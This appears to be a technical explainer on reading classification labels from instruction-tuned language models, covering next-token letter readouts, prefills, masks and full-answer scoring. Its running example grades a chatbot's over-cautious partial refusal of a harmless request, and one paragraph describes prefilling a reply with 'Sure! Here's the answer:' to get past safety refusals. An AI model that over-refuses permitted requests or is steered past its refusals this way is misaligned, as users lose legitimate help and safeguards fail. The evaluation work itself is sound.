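# Getting classification labels from instruction-tuned language models: lettered options, next-token probabilities and written answers

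## How a text generator is used as a classifier

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A large language model instead generates text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Researchers and companies still widely use language models as classifiers, because anyone can set up a new task by writing the question and the labels into the prompt (the text the model receives), without collecting training data. The evaluator then has to convert the model's output, which is either a set of probabilities or written text, into one of the labels. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different labels for the same input.

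### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a single letter, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. For any text, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

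$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary $V$. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

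The next-token distribution lists the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The simplest rule for picking is greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines as always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come next about a third of the time. Sampled text therefore varies from run to run, although the probabilities for the same input stay the same apart from small numerical differences.

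To classify a sentence's sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The word with the higher probability is the label. The program generates no text and ignores the probabilities of all other tokens.

### What instruction tuning changes

The sentiment prompt is an unfinished sentence, which suits a base model, a model that is trained only to predict the next token in large amounts of text and that continues whatever document it is given. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar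 for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Part of that further training is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google did this with a model of 137 billion parameters in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and tested the resulting model, FLAN, on kinds of task they had left out of the training. Without any solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), added a step that used people's preferences between the model's outputs as a reward signal. Lambert explains that developers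 usually leave the prompt out of the quantity that instruction tuning minimises. The model therefore learns to produce replies rather than to predict users' questions.

An instruction-tuned model also takes its input in a particular layout, called the chat template. The template puts a fixed marker before each message to show its role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. Another marker closes the message. After the last user message, the template usually adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn and leaves the turn empty. Some models do without this opening marker. The evaluator can also begin the assistant's message with text such as "Answer:", called a prefill, and have the model continue it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* covers both the opening marker and the setting for continuing a prefill.

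In an instruction-tuned model, the next-token distribution describes how a reply to a user is likely to begin, and a reply need not begin with a label. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that chat models given multiple-choice questions may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer. The first token can also look like a label when it isn't one. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) contrasts "I believe the answer is A", where the first token is not a label, with "A possible answer could be C", where the first token could be mistaken for the answer A.

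Tuned models can also strongly favor one opening token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Google's instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it assigns a probability of 0.995 to its most likely opening token. If that token is "The", all the labels together have a probability of less than 0.005. When the researchers forced replies to start with less likely tokens, the base model's accuracy fell as the forced token became less likely, but they found no matching loss for the tuned model. A high probability for an opening token may therefore reflect how the model usually starts its replies and carry little information about which answer is right.

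A good prompt removes much of this difficulty. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) asked four current tuned models for a single letter, with reasoning switched off. On average, each model put more than 99.4% of its next-token probability on the letters offered.

### One item and three ways to label it

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot refuses harmless questions. A user has asked it how to kill time at the airport. The chatbot has replied that killing time at the airport is unsafe, and has then listed some ways to pass the time there. The evaluator shows the question and the reply to a second model and asks which description fits the reply:

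A. complies  
B. partly complies  
C. refuses  
D. unclear

This item will serve as the example throughout. Three of its four classes come from *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, which distinguishes full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. *XSTest* labelled every response by hand, because refusals take many forms, which differ between models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a language model assign the same three classes, using a prompt that asks for the class directly and ends with "CLASS:". That prompt includes the airport reply as an example of partial refusal. The fourth class has a precedent in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort 7,376 replies into comply, refuse and ambiguous. It counts a reply that only asks the user for a missing text as ambiguous.

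The label depends heavily on how the prompt defines the classes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* has no class for partial compliance and counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. The airport reply would probably be an A under that rule, but it is a B under the rules in *ALTSTEER*. If the prompt doesn't specify how to label such a reply, no method of reading the model's output can make up for the omission.

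Once the definitions are fixed, the evaluator has three methods to choose from:

- In a next-token readout, the label is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token, and the model writes nothing.
- In full-answer scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the whole text of each option, here "complies", "partly complies", "refuses" and "unclear".
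- With a written answer, the model replies in its own words, and answer extraction (by a text pattern, a trained model or a person) maps the reply to one of the labels.

The methods differ in how much computation they need. The readout needs one run of the model per item, and *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for text classification, uses it partly for that reason. Full-answer scoring can require a separate run for every option, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). A written answer requires another step for each token, and the difference grows when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Geuter and colleagues measured 58 milliseconds per decision for their largest system without reasoning, and around two seconds on average when it reasoned on half of the questions.

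If a written answer contains no usable label, the evaluator at least knows that something went wrong. Reading next-token probabilities hides this kind of failure because it always returns a letter, even when the model would have written "I cannot help with that". With reasoning models, the evaluator must also choose the position in the output at which to read the probabilities. *System1-Arena* (2026) read the label probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-OSS only after the model had finished its reasoning message.

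### From ranked completions to listed options

Ranking candidate answers is the oldest of these practices in large language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the researchers gave the model several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, then compared the likelihoods of the possible completions. Since longer texts tend to be less probable, they mostly compared the likelihood per token. On three datasets, they got better results by dividing each completion's probability by its probability after a generic prompt such as "Answer:". For tasks with two classes, they used meaningful option names, "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. GPT-3 was a base model, and the label had to be a plausible continuation of the text.

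A few months later, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question with its four lettered options, and "Answer: ". The prediction was the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D. The scored answers were now all one token long, and the model had to connect each letter with the text beside it. The largest GPT-3 model reached 43.9% accuracy with solved examples, while the three smaller ones stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

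Wei and colleagues considered GPT-3's ranking method logically sound but imperfect, because an answer's probability may be split among the many ways of saying it. For example, other phrases for "yes" can lower the probability of the word "yes" itself. They therefore added the word OPTIONS and a list of the classes to the end of each classification task, so that the prompt specified which wordings counted. Most classification prompts for chat models now contain such a list.

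Lambert writes that likelihood scoring remains common for base models, while evaluators of tuned models generally let the model write and then look for the answer. On MMLU, for example, Tülu 3 is prompted to reason concisely and end with a sentence in a fixed format that names the letter. Long written reasoning before the answer became normal when reasoning models appeared at the end of 2024. In 2026, however, single-step classification returned in a commercial product, TypeSafe's Jev, which takes a situation, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. Geuter and colleagues obtained nearly the same performance from an openly available Gemma model by reading the probabilities of the option letters and applying a simple rescaling. The base version of that model did far worse than the tuned one on the same prompt, so instruction tuning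 improved the readout here, even though it also changes how replies begin.

### Where the choice of method matters

Benchmark scores are the most familiar case. Wang and colleagues scored Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from 2023, at 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers and at 34.9% by its first-token probabilities. In the same study, the two scores for Mixtral 8x7b differed by less than half a point. A reader comparing two published scores has to know which method and model produced each one.

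Labelled datasets have the same uncertainty. The format in which a model writes its labels can also have a large effect on its score. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained a Mistral model to write out labels for texts that could have several at once. On one dataset its F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.262 with single letters and 0.838 with a JSON list, a machine-readable format. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the cause of the gap is clear. The extraction pattern often failed on the letter answers, and the researchers counted every failure as wrong.

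In safety work, the labels are often the result. If the labelling method tends to mislabel B as A, a chatbot looks more willing to help than it is, and a developer who relies on those labels may not correct its excessive caution. Deployed systems also use models to make this kind of decision, such as checking a request against a policy or routing a support ticket, and no person reads the individual labels.

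Model judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, also depend on these methods. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the settings of widely used evaluation software. In AlpacaEval, 12 of 44 judge configurations read probabilities over a fixed set of answers. In OpenCompass, 27 of 131 quote a lettered question and take the first A or B in the judge's reply. The researchers also asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to forecast how many readers out of a hundred would correctly answer a quoted multiple-choice question. In 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token was instead a letter answering the quoted question. The evaluator in the airport example also quotes someone else's question to the labelling model. If that question had included lettered options, a next-token readout could have recorded the model's answer to it as a verdict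 on the chatbot.

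## Reading the label from the next-token distribution

For a next-token readout, the evaluator writes a prompt that contains the text and the lettered options, and places it in the chat template, up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, meaning one trip through its layers without generating anything. The pass yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. Only the last position matters here, because its logits score the candidates for the first token of the reply. From these the evaluator picks out the logits of the label tokens and applies softmax to them alone:

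$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of the token that stands for label $k$, and the sum runs over the $K$ labels instead of the whole vocabulary. The predicted label is the one with the largest $p(k)$. This label also has the largest logit, so the evaluator needs the restricted softmax only to get probabilities.

The classification benchmark *BTZSC* applies the procedure to seven tuned models and 22 English datasets. Its prompt introduces the model as a text classifier, asks for "EXACTLY ONE LETTER", gives the text and the options, and ends with "Answer: The correct option is letter". Each option is a short description, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". Average F1 ranged from 0.28 for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to 0.67 for Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion. Size accounts for only part of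 the difference, since Qwen3-4B scored 0.65 while the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini both scored 0.43.

### What renormalising hides

Suppose that the labelling model has read the airport question and reply, and that its next-token distribution looks like this. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Renormalised over the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | |
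| A (complies) | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| B (partly complies) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| C (refuses) | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| D (unclear) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| all other tokens | 0.05 | |

The four letters have a total probability of 0.25, which is the label mass. Dividing each letter's probability by the label mass gives the right-hand column. The restricted softmax returns the same values because the sum over the full vocabulary cancels out. The readout is A, although a grader who counts partial compliance separately would choose B.

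The renormalised 0.48 is the conditional probability of A given that the reply begins with one of the four letters. If every letter were a hundred times less likely, the label mass would be 0.0025 and the right-hand column would stay the same. The column also leaves out answers that come after "Sure". If 80% of replies with that opening went on to choose B and the other 20% chose C, B would have a total probability of 0.03 + 0.56 = 0.59, compared with 0.12 for A. The readout can therefore differ from the written answer, and Wang and colleagues found that this happened often in the chat models they tested. Even when the label mass is high, a model may favor a letter regardless of the text beside it, and some methods try to divide that preference out.

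Label mass can be very low in practice. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested 26 small open models that were popular in late 2023. They asked whether each of 885 statements was true, in five wordings, with the options "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". The prompt asked for only the letter, and the base models also saw eight solved examples. For 17 of the 26 models, the summed probability of A, B, C and D came out as zero, and 15 of those 17 gave the same letter for almost every statement. Another five models had a total above zero, in some cases close to 100%, but chose A nearly every time, although "Yes" was the right answer for only about 5% of the statements.

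Khatun and Brown concluded that most of these models did not understand the task, and they questioned whether picking the largest of four tiny probabilities makes sense. Zephyr-7b-alpha was a partial exception in their results. It had a label mass of zero, yet it mostly answered "No" and kept doing so when they shuffled the options. They do not say whether they read the token for a bare letter or for a letter after a space, and a program that reads the wrong one will find almost no probability there.

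Later evidence shows that the correct letter can rank above the other letters even when all of them are unlikely. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* measured how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, it was a valid letter on 2.4% of items. When only the letters were compared, the same model was right on 97.1%. Gemma-2-9B got 31.8% of SciQ right by the same readout, and 98.3% after a change to how its reply began. Low label mass is therefore a warning that the readout may be wrong, and an evaluator can check by comparing some items against known labels.

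Not all tuned models have this problem. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) had models choose between words such as "Red" and "Blue", and tuned models put more probability on the relevant words than their base versions did, with two exceptions on one dataset. The figures above 99.4% that Geuter and colleagues obtained from four current models also support this. Label mass depends on both the model and the prompt, and the evaluator can compute it from the same forward pass.

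### Which token stands for a label

Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a letter and the same letter after a space as two different tokens. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, and each has its own logit. Which one naturally comes next depends on how the prompt ends. After "Answer:", the usual next token is " D". If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, the next token has to be "D", even though the tokenizer would normally keep the space with the letter when splitting "Answer: D".

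*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. For the tuned models, the researchers placed "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. On MMLU, reading the letter together with its space raised accuracy for all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, which moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. The largest difference on any test was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B, which rose from 63.3% to 75.0%. The paper's text attributes this gain to the HellaSwag dataset, but its full results list it under TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions. The choice of convention also affected how well the probabilities matched actual accuracy. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, the average mismatch fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

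The difference vanished when the researchers labelled the options with numbers, because the tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so both conventions end on the same token. Matching the letters in the option list doesn't explain the difference. The bare letter matches the original list, so adding a space before each letter in the list should have increased the advantage of reading the letter with a space before it, but the gap for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 2.5 points to 1.4. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the gap fell to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

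*Mind the Gap* also found both conventions in published research and in widely used evaluation software. The choice of convention alone may explain a difference of a point or two between two papers' scores for the same model. Evaluators who are unsure which token a model is more likely to produce can add the probabilities of "A" and " A", and do the same for the other letters, before comparing the options.

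A label can also consist of several tokens. "Partly complies" has at least two, and a readout at a single position covers only the first. If the airport prompt had another class called "partly refuses", the two labels would start with the same token and the readout would give them the same probability. Single letters avoid this, but the English alphabet has only 52, counting upper and lower case. BANKING77, one of the datasets in *BTZSC*, sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 classes, so the evaluator needs other symbols and has to check that each is one token.

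The letter may also come later in the reply than the evaluator expects. Chat models may open with a space, a line break or the word "Answer". The system message in *Mind the Gap* specifies replies of the form "Answer: X". A model that follows this instruction begins with "Answer", so a program that reads only the first token compares the letters' probabilities before the model reaches its answer.

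### Supplying the start of the reply

A prefill such as "The correct option is:" deals with this by moving the readout to a position where a letter is the natural next token. In the airport example, the prefill would fill the position where "Sure" had a probability of 0.70.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* tested prefilling the answer with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" on eight tuned models and 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to the prompt to answer only with one of the options. For Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, the instruction helped almost as much as the prefill, raising accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, compared with 72.1% for the prefill. For Ministral-8B, the instruction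 reduced accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%, while the prefill raised it to 63.9%. The prefill was more dependable, but it lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a set of questions about moral choices.

The prefill changed the whole next-token distribution as well as how the letters ranked. The share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4-14B, it rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so evaluators who use a prefill should still record the label mass.

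It also reduced the risk of mistaking the article "A" for an answer. The researchers counted how many different tokens came second in replies that opened with a valid letter. A full stop or the end of the message should usually follow an answer letter, whereas almost any noun or adjective could follow the article. They found that the number of different second tokens for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU fell from about 42 to about 5.

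With a prefill, the probabilities describe a reply that the model might never have begun. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which an attacker starts the reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get past a refusal. An evaluator who supplies the start of the answer may suppress refusals and requests for clarification in the same way. This matters little for a science quiz, but more when the text to be labelled is sensitive or when the evaluator wants to measure refusals.

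Some companies no longer let developers prefill the assistant's message. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models return an error when a developer tries to do so. For classification, the guide recommends structured outputs, which make the reply follow a given format, or tools whose fields accept only listed values.

### Masks and constrained decoding

Structured outputs of this kind usually rest on constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the required format. One can describe the block as a mask on the logits. If $L$ is the set of tokens allowed at the current position, the masked logits are:

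$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v & \text{if } v \in L \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, softmax gives the blocked tokens a probability of zero, which leaves the restricted softmax over $L$. If $L$ consists of the four letters, greedy decoding picks the letter with the highest logit, which is the same letter the readout gives. In the airport example, the model would write A. Forcing a chat model to answer with one letter is therefore not an independent check on the readout, and it hides low label mass just as much as the readout does.

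The equivalence depends on greedy decoding. If the program samples from the masked distribution, it returns A in 48% of runs and C in 36%. Software with full access to the model can take the highest logit directly, but a commercial service may not allow this. Anthropic documents that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any non-default temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, so a developer cannot request greedy decoding by setting it to zero.

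When labels have several tokens, the equivalence fails even under greedy decoding. Suppose the model must write out one of the label texts, "partly refuses" is now a fifth class, and each word is one token. After masking, the first word is "partly" with probability 0.45, "complies" with 0.40, "refuses" with 0.10 and "unclear" with 0.05. Greedy decoding takes "partly", whose probability is the combined probability of the two labels that start with it. If the next word is then "complies" with probability 0.6 and "refuses" with 0.4, the program writes "partly complies", which has a total probability of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. A comparison of whole labels would have chosen "complies", which has a probability of 0.40.

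The mask can mislead even if no two labels share a first word. With the original four classes, "complies" is the only word allowed after "partly", so the masked model gives it a probability of 1. Without the mask, the model might have favoured "because" and given "complies" hardly any probability. The renormalisation that hid the 0.70 for "Sure" happens at every step, and it can't be detected from the finished label.

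A softer version of the mask adds a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that accepts values from −100 to 100, where the extremes should ban a token or force its selection. Adding the same value to the logits of all four letters preserves their order, and greedy decoding still returns the readout's label. Khatun and Brown tried a similar setting on their open models and gave it up. Some models answered only "A", while others produced punctuation or fragments such as "Schw". A true mask makes such fragments impossible, but it would not change the answers of a model that always chose "A".

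### What the interface returns

Anyone who runs an open model can read every logit, but a commercial service usually returns only a list of log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The A in the airport example, at 0.12, would appear as about −2.12. According to Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, a third-party rendering of OpenAI's reference, a user can request at most 20 alternatives at each position. OpenAI also warns that support for individual settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. If a service returns no log-probabilities, the evaluator has to use written answers instead. A few classification services return only probabilities, with no written answer.

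A list of the top 20 tokens is enough to find the winning label as long as it includes at least one option letter. Every token outside the list is less likely than every token on it, so a missing letter cannot be the winner. The probabilities of missing letters are harder to recover. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers from different countries, divides the probability left over after the 20 listed tokens equally among the missing options, up to a cap, and then renormalises.

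The airport example shows how large an error such a rule can introduce. If an interface returned only the three most likely tokens, the evaluator would see "Sure", A and C, with a probability of 0.09 left for all other tokens. An equal split gives 0.045 each to B and D, whose true values are 0.03 and 0.01. After renormalising over the four letters, A has 0.40 instead of 0.48. With 20 tokens, the error is usually far smaller. For Gemma4-31B-it on a set of arithmetic problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* found that the 20th most likely opening token had an average probability of about 3 in 10 million, and any token missing from the list would be even less likely.

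The rule is most questionable when no letter appears in the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* then assigns the same probability to every option, so a model that never came close to naming an option looks the same in the results as one that was evenly divided between them. Because even division is a substantive finding in a study of opinions, it would be safer to count items with no letter in the list separately as missing.

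### One pass per text or one per label

Listing the options saves the most passes when there are many labels. On BANKING77, the letter readout in *BTZSC* needs one pass per text, whereas scoring each label separately would need 77. The saving in computation is smaller, because the single prompt has to contain all the labels. Leaving the instructions aside, for a text of $n$ tokens and $K$ labels of $m$ tokens each, the model processes $n + Km$ tokens in one pass, or $K(n + m)$ tokens in separate passes. The questions in BANKING77 average 13 tokens. If each label description had 15, the single pass would process 1,168 tokens and the separate passes 2,156, a saving of a little under half. The saving grows with the length of the text, since separate passes process the text again for each label.

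The slower approach can be more accurate. *BTZSC* also tested Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a model trained to judge whether a document fits a query. For each label, the prompt contains a yes-or-no question about whether the description matches the text, then an empty reasoning section so that the next token should be the answer. A softmax over only the "yes" and "no" tokens gives the label's score, and the highest-scoring label is the prediction. This model reached an average F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for Qwen3-8B, a general chat model of the same size that chose among lettered options.

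Most of the reranker's lead came from datasets with many classes. It scored 0.69 against the letter readout's 0.39 on BANKING77, and 0.67 against 0.39 on a set of voice assistant requests with 59 classes. The two models scored about the same on several two-class datasets, and the letter readout did better at detecting threats in Wikipedia comments, with 0.72 against 0.58. Because the reranker had extra training, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the method. The results still suggest testing a letter readout with particular care when the list of labels is long, which is also when separate passes take the most compute.

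## Scoring letters, label words or whole answers

A letter readout compares symbols that have no meaning outside the prompt. An evaluator can instead compare the probabilities of the label words or of the full answer texts, so the model doesn't have to connect each option with a letter. However, these scores also depend on each text's length and how common its wording is, which have nothing to do with whether the label is right.

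### Three scores for an answer text

For full-answer scoring, the evaluator appends one candidate answer to the prompt and runs the model over the combined text. The run yields the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the score is:

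$$S_{\text{sum}}(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The length-normalised score, which GPT-3's developers mostly used, divides by the number of tokens to offset the advantage of short answers:

$$S_{\text{mean}}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\, S_{\text{sum}}(a)$$

The other correction that GPT-3's developers used divides by the answer's probability without the question, after a neutral prompt $u$ such as "Answer:". In logarithms, this is a subtraction:

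$$S_{\text{PMI}}(a) = \log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a \mid u)$$

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the question and answer. It is positive if the question makes the answer more likely. Computing it takes a second run of the model for each answer.

The three scores can pick three different labels. In this invented example for the airport reply, each word is one token:

| Answer | Probability with the question | Probability without it | Sum | Mean | PMI |
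|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complies | 0.10 | 0.20 | **−2.30** | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| partly complies | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0.04 | −2.53 | **−1.26** | 0.69 |
| refuses | 0.06 | 0.02 | −2.81 | −2.81 | **1.10** |
| unclear | 0.01 | 0.02 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −0.69 |

The sum picks "complies", the mean picks "partly complies" and PMI picks "refuses". The mean happens to be right, but largely because "complies" is easy to predict after "partly". A label of several tokens can get a high average this way even if its first token is unlikely. PMI picks "refuses" because the question triples the probability of a word that was rare to begin with.

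Only the sum converts directly to label probabilities. A softmax over the sums is the model's conditional distribution over the label texts, as *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out in a study of biomedical text classification. In the example, the softmax gives 0.40, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.04. The length-normalised score is a heuristic without that interpretation.

Dividing by length can also make classification worse. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared scores on eight classification datasets, with no solved examples in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, length normalisation raised macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes, here out of 100) from 36.8 to 57.6 on DBpedia, but lowered it from 58.5 to 17.7 on AG News, a news-topic dataset. Llama's average over all eight datasets fell from 30.6 to 24.9. Mistral 7B's average also fell, while Qwen2.5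 7B's rose slightly. A correction that both normalises and calibrates the scores of whole labels brought Llama's average to 46.7.

Some evaluators divide by the number of characters or bytes to make the result depend less on how a tokenizer splits the text. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, does this with bytes for base models and has tuned models write their answers. However, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating base models, notes that dividing by characters slightly helps some models on a yes-or-no test only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

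### Competition between wordings

A text's wording distorts its score, as its length does. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "Bathtub", which is not listed, is a much likelier reply and takes probability away from it. In another example from the paper, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when the first option is written as "U.S. of A."

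PMI is meant to correct for this, since a rare wording is also rare without the question. On OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 model got 33.2% right using the sum, 43.8% using the mean and 58.0% using PMI. Holtzman and colleagues tested 16 dataset splits. For every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, PMI came first or tied for first on at least 62.5% of the datasets they compared.

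They also tried removing the competition altogether. COPA, a test of causal reasoning, gives the start of a sentence, such as "The bar closed because", and asks which ending is more plausible, "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The researchers reversed the items so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each cause. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and the equally sensible "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the second some 50 times less likely. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after both of these causes.

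Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason the sum and the mean do worse than PMI, but their overall accuracies support this only weakly. Reversing the items improved the sum's accuracy for four of the eight models but lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest.

PMI can also discard useful information, such as how odd an answer is in itself. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, and the wrong endings are machine-written and often odd even without the description. The largest GPT-3 model scored 77.2% there with the mean and 53.5% with PMI. Gu and colleagues tested 15 later base models and found that dividing by the number of characters was best for all of them on HellaSwag, while PMI was best for all of them on OpenBookQA. They therefore fixed one normalisation per dataset, which stayed within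 about one point of the best choice on every task. An evaluator with a new set of labels has no such results and needs some items with known labels to choose a score.

None of these scores lets the model compare the options, so an answer such as "none of the above" makes little sense. Listing the options in the prompt, as FLAN's developers did, solves this, and the evaluator can still score the full text of each answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) treats this as a separate format, with the answers listed after dashes instead of letters. However, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that leaving the options out prevents their order from affecting the result.

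### Binding a letter to its option

With lettered options, a model must work out both which option is right and which letter stands for it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the second ability multiple-choice symbol binding. GPT-3 often lacked it. Given the options A (Pizza), B (Lollipop) and C (French beans), it chose A. When the researchers reversed the list, it still chose A, which now stood for French beans.

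To measure binding, they presented each question with its options in every possible order and recorded the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. Four options have 24 orders, and a model that always picks the same letter scores 25%. The measure captures only consistency, so a model that always chooses the same wrong answer scores 100%. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the largest InstructGPT model and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, were far more consistent than GPT-3. A smaller InstructGPT model scored close to 25%, so instruction tuning alone was not enough to make a model consistent.

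The better scoring method depended on binding, the model's ability to link each letter to its answer. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 reached 57.4% with its best full-answer score and 41.4% with letters, while Codex reached 65.6% with full answers and 83.0% with letters. Over 20 datasets, letters beat full answers for Codex by an average of 8.3 points without solved examples and 9.7 points with several. The comparison gave full-answer scoring an advantage, because the researchers picked its best normalisation for each dataset after seeing the test results. Full-answer scoring needed 4.3 times as many calls to the model.

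Full-answer scores also depend on surface details such as capitalisation. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of the answer texts on three datasets, full-answer accuracy fell by 12.4 points on average, while letter accuracy fell by 1.3. The letters had not changed, and Codex could still process the altered options.

Further training does not always teach a model to bind each letter to its option well. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions still preferred some options for reasons other than their content. Including the text of the options in the training objective, along with the letters, reduced this bias.

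### How the letter is chosen inside the model

Studies of model internals support this division into two steps. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that produce the answer letter in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla.

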